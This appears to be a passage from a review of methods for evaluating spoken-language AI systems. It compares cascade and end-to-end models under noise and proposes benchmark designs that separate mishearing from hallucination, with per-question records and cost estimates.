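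Agents that misheard a caller sometimes went on to invent information. In the three configurations that Ray and Barres analysed in detail, the first value the agent noted was wrong in 42–69% of cases. The agents often checked a wrong value by reading it back to the caller or asking for the spelling, but only 24–37% of the values they checked ended up correct. Often they insisted on the error or hallucinated a replacement. A single label such as "transcription" or "hallucination" does not describe such a call well.

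*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on simulated calls to companies. Among the seven cascades, those that transcribed names, codes and dates more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. However, seven systems is a small sample, and they differed in more than their recognisers. Of two that used the same recogniser, Nova-3, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% of its tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 46.5%, so the language model evidently mattered too.

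### Whether end-to-end models escape the problem

An end-to-end model can answer without first producing a transcript, so it might still answer correctly when an unclear word would cause an error in a cascade. The table compares how many points each kind of system lost when the speech became harder.

| Test | What made the speech harder | Cascade | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa, classification and common-sense questions | Background chatter as loud as the speech | 0.5–4.2 | 3.9–12.7 on two of three tasks |
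| Jung and Choi, Korean questions | Noise as loud as the speech | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Choi and colleagues, smart-home commands | Background chatter as loud as the speech | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Nesterenko and colleagues, answerable questions | Human voices instead of a synthetic one | 22.7 | 9.1 |
| Bogavelli and colleagues, tasks on calls | French accent and café noise | 19 | Under 5 |

Four of the five comparisons favour end-to-end models, but Billa found the opposite. Gemini 2.0 Flash was two points better than a cascade at judging whether sentences were positive or negative when the audio was clear, but nearly six points worse in loud chatter. Billa attributes the cascade's lead in noise to Whisper, which was trained on a large and varied set of recordings.

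That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Korean and smart-home tests used the same version of Whisper and got the opposite result. Billa tested the end-to-end models Gemini 2.0 Flash, Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, while the other two tests used Qwen2.5-Omni. Robustness to noise probably depends more on the particular model and its training than on whether it writes a transcript.

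Some of the evidence for end-to-end models is also weaker than it seems. In Jung and Choi's test, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 85.0 on clean spoken questions, while the cascade's language model scored 81.9 even with perfect text, so transcription errors explain only part of Qwen2.5-Omni's lead. In heavy noise, though, Qwen2.5-Omni kept 74% of its clean score and the cascade kept 64%. Bogavelli and colleagues tested only three fully end-to-end agents, with 90 calls under each condition and three attempts at each, so they could have missed a modest loss.

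End-to-end models have a less certain advantage when the exact word matters. Choi and colleagues found that they were better than cascades at identifying the type of request made to a home assistant. For the larger models, the gap was 7 points in the loudest chatter. For details such as dates and music genres, the smaller end-to-end model and its cascade were almost level in noise. When one speaker asked for rap music, the cascade transcribed the request correctly and output rap as the genre, but the end-to-end model output rock. Without a transcript, nobody can tell whether the end-to-end model misrecognized the word or recognized "rap" and output a different genre anyway.

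Tay and colleagues' main argument for keeping speech recognition is that a transcript gives developers a record they can search, audit and use to trigger other software, whereas the failures of a model without one may be harder to detect and correct. They suggest hybrid systems that write a transcript and also process the sound directly. WildASR measured transcripts rather than agents, so it cannot show that such a system would make fewer mistakes. The argument that a transcript makes mistakes easier to find is persuasive, provided that the model worked from that transcript.

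A transcript protects people from errors only if someone checks it. The language model that read "Feet down" acted on it without checking. In a conversation, the caller is usually the best person to check. When Ray and Barres instructed their agents to ask for a spelling, read the value back and correct it before saving, the share of tasks that succeeded in all three sound conditions rose by 14–31 points. Calls took 21–28 seconds longer, and the agents still failed on about half of the tasks or more, even though the simulated callers were patient and spelled everything correctly.

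## How a test can tell mishearing from invention

Benchmark developers could check for misheard words when scoring. For each answer, they would need to judge separately whether the model heard the words correctly and whether the answer follows from the words it heard. The table shows the four combinations, with a reply to the mountie question for each. Only the words that the question depends on count, because missing a "the" rarely changes an answer.

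| | Answer supported by the words as heard | Answer not supported by them |
|---|---|---|
| **Heard rightly ("mountie")** | Toronto | Toronto, because the speaker mentions a parade there |
| **Heard wrongly ("Amante")** | New York City | New York City, because the speaker says Amante lives in Brooklyn |

The bottom left reply is a mishearing, the top right is an invention, and the bottom right is both. The right-hand column also includes reasoning errors, such as answering "New York City" after hearing "mountie" correctly. A judge can often recognise an invention because it adds a claim about the recording. Refusals fit none of the four cells and should be counted separately.

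To see what the table adds, suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 40 wrong. For simplicity, assume no answer is both misheard and invented.

| Out of 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong because the answer follows a wrong transcript | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong because the answer is invented | 15 | 35 |
| Error rate on an ordinary benchmark | 40% | 40% |
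| Lowest possible error rate with the correct transcript | 15% | 35% |

An ordinary benchmark reports a 40% error rate for both systems, although System A mainly needs better speech recognition and System B would gain little from it. Supplying the correct transcript would remove at most 25 of System A's errors, and probably fewer, because the model could still invent answers to the questions it had misheard. System A invented answers to 15 of the 75 questions it heard correctly, or one in five. At the same rate, it would still get 5 of the other 25 wrong, and its error rate would fall to 20%.

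### Asking again with the correct words

A benchmark that tests cascades could have the language model answer every question twice, once from the recogniser's transcript and once, as a control, from the correct text. A few answers may change by chance, because a model's output can be partly random.

Jung and Choi's Korean experiment included this control. Counting only answers that match the key exactly, Qwen2.5-7B got 27.1% of the questions wrong with the correct text and 27.7% wrong with transcripts of clean speech, so transcription accounted for about 2% of its errors on clean speech. In heavy noise, it got 54.4% wrong, and the correct text would have removed half of those errors. Depending on how noisy a benchmark's recordings are, most of the failures could be attributed to either the recogniser or the language model.

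These are net figures. If the correct text fixes 30 wrong answers on a 100-question test but makes 3 lucky ones wrong, the error rate falls by 27 points, not 30. A benchmark should therefore publish both answers to each question.

Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CoSE-E*, turned this comparison into a score for speech recognisers. Their 1,212 synthesised requests to personnel and computer-support departments mix English with another language. A language model wrote three questions about each request, and GPT-4.1 answered them from the reference transcript and again from the recogniser's transcript. The answer error rate is

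$$\text{answer error rate} = \frac{\text{questions whose answer changes}}{\text{all questions}}$$

On the requests that mix Spanish and English, Qwen3-Omni and Deepgram's Nova-3 both had a word error rate of 4.2%, but their answer error rates were 2.7% and 8.8%. Nova-3 evidently made more errors in words that affected the answers. Smaller differences are less informative. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an answer error rate of 3.3%, only about five more changed answers out of 777 than Qwen3-Omni had.

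Differences in spelling and script also don't affect the answer error rate. Gemini 3 Flash wrote some of its Mandarin in traditional characters, and converting them to simplified ones cut its word error rate from 16.7% to 9.0% but left its answer error rate at 5.9%.

Gupta and colleagues' questions all have answers in the reference transcript, so their score measures the damage done by transcription but not how often a model invents answers. Adding questions that the transcript cannot answer would measure this. If GPT-4.1 answered such a question when given the correct transcript, mishearing could not be the cause.

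### Scoring the words a task depends on

The two rows of the table require a test of particular words, for which an average word error rate is a poor substitute. In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) focus on terms that software has to receive exactly, such as product codes, doses and web addresses. They wrote workplace scripts around 1,482 of these terms, and 85 people read the scripts aloud in 300 recordings.

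GPT-5.5 judges whether each term is recoverable from the transcript. A phone number without its hyphens passes, but "500 micrograms" fails if the speaker said 500 milligrams. Its judgments matched a human reviewer's on all 200 decisions in a sample. One score is the share of terms that are recoverable, and the stricter task success rate is the share of recordings in which every term is recoverable. These scores can differ from the word error rate, as four of the 19 systems show.

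| Recogniser | Word error rate | Terms recovered | Recordings with every term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.8% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 8.2% | 90.9% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |

AssemblyAI's system had the lowest word error rate but came twelfth on terms recovered. Even the best systems lost at least one term in nearly a third of the recordings. That is about what one would expect, since the average recording has five terms. If each term is recovered independently with probability 0.918, all of them are recovered about 66% of the time.

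Across the 19 systems, the rank correlation between word error rate and terms recovered was −0.28. It was −0.73 in the paper's first version, which covered 12 systems and counted harmless formatting differences as errors. Because both the set of systems and the error measure changed, the strength of the correlation is uncertain.

A transcript can look excellent and still be useless for a task. In an example from Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), a separate run of the same test, GPT-4o transcribed a request about a returned parcel almost perfectly. But it got three of the four important terms wrong, writing "lakeroot" for "lakeroute" in a web address, "RMA-WROMG" for "RMA-WRONG", and "SN-KHR-2001" for the serial number "SN-K8R-2001".

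VoiceCodeBench has no questions about its recordings, so it covers only the rows of the table. Its speakers also dictated carefully, spelling out symbols. But developers of a question-answering benchmark could borrow the idea by marking the words each answer depends on and reporting whether those words were transcribed correctly.

### Testing one system at three levels

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechIQ*, tested both hearing and answering on the same 800 recordings of company earnings calls, parliamentary speeches and medical speech. They gave each system three scores:

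- **Remembering:** the word error rate of its transcript.
- **Understanding:** how similarly a language model interprets that transcript and the reference. Llama 3.1 receives each text with a request to sum it up in one word, and software compares the model's internal numbers just before it answers. A second request asks for the background situation, and the lower similarity counts.
- **Applying:** accuracy on three multiple-choice questions per recording, which GPT-4o wrote from the reference transcript. One option is always "None of the above".

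Wan and colleagues then combined the scores into a speech "IQ", with an average of 100. The results below are for models from 2025 or earlier.

| System | Word error rate | Similarity | Correct answers | Speech IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: Whisper v2 with GPT-4o corrections, Qwen2-7B | 12.2% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 108.6 |
| Cascade: Canary, Qwen2-7B | 11.2% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 107.8 |
| End-to-end: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.9% | 95.3% | 96.6% | 107.9 |
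| End-to-end: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.4% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 107.1 |
| End-to-end: Qwen2-Audio | 20.0% | 92.8% | 83.9% | 103.9 |
| End-to-end: SALMONN | 14.7% | 93.1% | 60.3% | 101.0 |

The separate scores are more useful than the combined one. SALMONN's transcripts were better than Gemini's, but it answered far fewer questions correctly. A cascade built on SALMONN's language model, Vicuna, got 87.3% right with a word error rate only three points lower. SALMONN's main weakness was therefore probably in using the words, although averages cannot show what caused any particular wrong answer.

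Wan and colleagues also used agreement between models to find faulty answer keys. They checked a recording by hand if more than half of the systems got a question about it wrong. This flagged only 26 cases, and in 17 of them the recording did not support any of the substantive options. The other nine were presumably just hard, which is why the manual check is necessary. The method can also miss errors, because systems that make the same mistake as the key will agree with it. This is a risk for the recordings from VoxPopuli, where several recognisers repeat mistakes in the reference transcripts.

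The 17 faulty questions then served as a small hallucination test, in which any choice except "None of the above" counted as a hallucination. Qwen2-Audio hallucinated on 4 of them and a cascade with the same language model on 2. DeSTA2 hallucinated on 12 and its matching cascade, built on Llama 3, on 7. Wan and colleagues suggest that audio models' tendency to hallucinate comes from their language models. The DeSTA2 result fits this idea, but 17 questions is a very small sample.

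Two of Wan and colleagues' examples fall in the bottom row of the table. In the first, the speech recogniser transcribed the company name "Nexi" as "net". When asked which entity was more exposed, Llama 3 answered "(B) Net", although option B was "Nexi". Wan and colleagues call this a hallucination, but choosing the option that sounds most like the transcript seems reasonable. An ordinary benchmark would mark the answer correct and would not detect the transcription error.

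In the second example, about new markets, the transcript has "Nordics or Dash" and the keyed answer is "Nordics and Dutch". DeSTA2 chose the keyed option but, in one of its five attempts, added that Dash was probably Dashlane, a password manager company. It had misheard a word and then invented an explanation for it. The key may also be wrong, since the speaker could have said "DACH", a common business term for Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

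### Supplying the observation and the rule separately

A correct transcript cannot show whether a model failed because it lacked a fact or because it could not apply one. *AuDiR*, the test by Wei and colleagues, addresses this by adding information in steps. One question asks how fast a passing car was going. The observation is the pitch of the engine as the car approaches (*f*ₐ) and as it drives away (*f*ᵣ). The rule is the Doppler effect, which gives

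$$v = c \times \frac{f_a - f_r}{f_a + f_r}$$

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If the pitch drops from 440 to 390 hertz, the speed is 343 × 50 / 830, or about 21 metres per second (74 kilometres per hour). The answer key comes from the car's cruise control, so it does not depend on anybody's analysis of the sound.

Wei and colleagues gave Gemini-3.8-flash each of the 201 questions in four forms.

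| What the model received with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recording | 29.3% |
| Recording and rule | 31.3% |
| Recording, rule and written observation | 98.5% |
| Rule, without the recording | 23.9% |

They classify each question by which of the three runs with the recording first produced a correct answer. Under this classification, Gemini could answer 59 questions, lacked knowledge on 20 and failed to perceive the sound on 122. No question counted as a failure to apply the rule.

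Overall, Gemini could do the physics but could not extract the measurements from the sound. The labels for single questions are less reliable. Supplying the rule corrected 20 answers but made 16 correct answers wrong, so much of the "missing knowledge" could be lucky guessing among four options. Wei and colleagues ran each version only once, and no human listeners have checked that the written observations are audible.

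AuDiR provides little direct evidence about speech. Only 12 of its questions involve a human voice, and those concern isolated vowels. Gemini identified 10 of them without help. But the method could work for spoken questions, with the correct words as the observation. In the mountie example, the rule would be that mounties are Canadian police officers. This rule would also reveal which word to listen for, but including it in a list of facts about many professions would reduce the problem.

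### When the model writes no transcript

All of this is harder with an end-to-end model, because a transcript it writes on request may not match what it relied on for its answer. Wan and colleagues' results suggest how misleading such a transcript can be. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the worst word error rate in the table above but nearly the best answers. When Qwen2-7B answered from Gemini's transcripts, it got 95.1% right, so they contained most of what the questions required. (The published table labels this run as Gemini 1.5 Pro, apparently by mistake.) For Qwen2-Audio, direct answers were about as accurate as those based on its transcripts (83.9% and 84.2%).

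Sets of answers with similar average scores can still contain different mistakes, so it would help to compare them question by question. If a text model gives the same wrong answer from the requested transcript but the right answer from the correct transcript, mishearing is the likely cause. For a single important term, the tester can also ask the audio model to repeat just that term and use VoiceCodeBench's scoring without a full transcript.

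The correct-transcript control also works for end-to-end models, but its result is harder to interpret because these models often handle text better than speech. The transcript may help even if the model had recognised the spoken words. AuDiR has the same limitation, and Wei and colleagues warn that success with the written observation does not reveal where in the model the information was lost.

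A model that receives both a recording and a transcript may ignore the recording. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) describes a test for this in which the model gets a recording with a transcript that contradicts it, a warning that the transcript may be wrong, and an instruction to answer from what it hears. If the model still follows the transcript, it is relying on the text, so its correct answers with a correct transcript are no evidence that it understood the sound.

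Another option is to use a cascade with the same language model as a stand-in for the audio model, as Billa did. On three tasks that required only the words, Ultravox agreed closely with its matching cascade (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 to 0.93), so the cascade's transcript is reasonable evidence of what Ultravox heard. Qwen2-Audio agreed less closely with its cascade (0.54 to 0.85), which makes that cascade a less reliable guide. Using a different language model in the cascade lowered its agreement with Ultravox on the common-sense questions from 0.78 to 0.65.

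Some researchers instead read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, attributes 56.9% of wrong answers to comprehension, 25.2% to perception and 4.2% to hallucination. It also classes 65.8% of correct answers about dialects and languages as lucky guesses. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) examines failures by four models that wrote out their reasoning, and attributes over 85% of these failures to the reasoning because the models had quoted the speech accurately. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) labels every reasoning step, which can separate a misrecognised word from a later bad inference.

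However, written reasoning is weak evidence of what a model heard. In an example from *SonicBench* (2026), a model correctly compared the echo in two recordings when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it described the sound wrongly and chose the wrong recording. Someone reading only the reasoning would conclude that the model had misheard.

### What to record for each question, and what it costs

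A benchmark that covered the whole table would have to publish the following for every question about speech.

| Record | What it shows | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The words the answer depends on, checked by ear | What the model should have heard | A person listens to every recording |
| The transcript a cascade used | What its language model received | Storage only |
| A transcript requested from an end-to-end model | What the model probably heard | One run per recording |
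| The answer from the correct transcript | Whether the right words change the answer | One run per question |
| The answer without the recording | Whether the question gives the answer away | One run per question |
| Whether the model answered or declined | Refusals, separately from errors | None if a judge already reads the reply |
| Whether the words as heard support the answer | Mishearing or invention | One more judgement per answer, with human checks on a sample |

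To make the last judgement, a judge must compare the answer with both the correct transcript and the model's own. If "Gillian" appears only in the model's transcript, the name was probably misheard, and if it appears in neither, it was probably invented. A useful safeguard in *VoxMem* (2026), a test of memory for long spoken conversations, is that the judge never sees the list of error types. It reports only where in the conversation the wrong answer came from, if anywhere, and fixed rules then assign the type.

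The amount of computation required is moderate. The speech part of MISHAP-Bench has 1,000 recordings and 4,000 questions, so an ordinary test of an end-to-end model takes 4,000 runs. The requested transcripts would add 1,000 runs, the answers from the correct text 4,000 and the answers without the recording another 4,000, for a total of 13,000. Repeating only the questions the model answered wrong would take fewer runs, but it would miss right answers that change when the model gets the correct text. Asking every question five times and taking the majority answer, as Wan and colleagues did, reduces the effect of chance but takes five times as many answering runs.

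Transcription itself is cheap. Vals AI puts the cost of transcribing a recording of about a minute at $0.0007 with Whisper Large-v3 Turbo, and at roughly 25 times as much with the most accurate system it tested. Even at the higher price, transcribing 1,000 such recordings would cost less than $20.

Human listening is likely to be the largest expense. Developers could reduce it by checking only the questions that most models get wrong, which left Wan and colleagues with 26 cases to review. If the recordings are hard to hear, this check could miss errors in the answer key, because models that all mishear a word in the same way can give the same wrong answer as the key.
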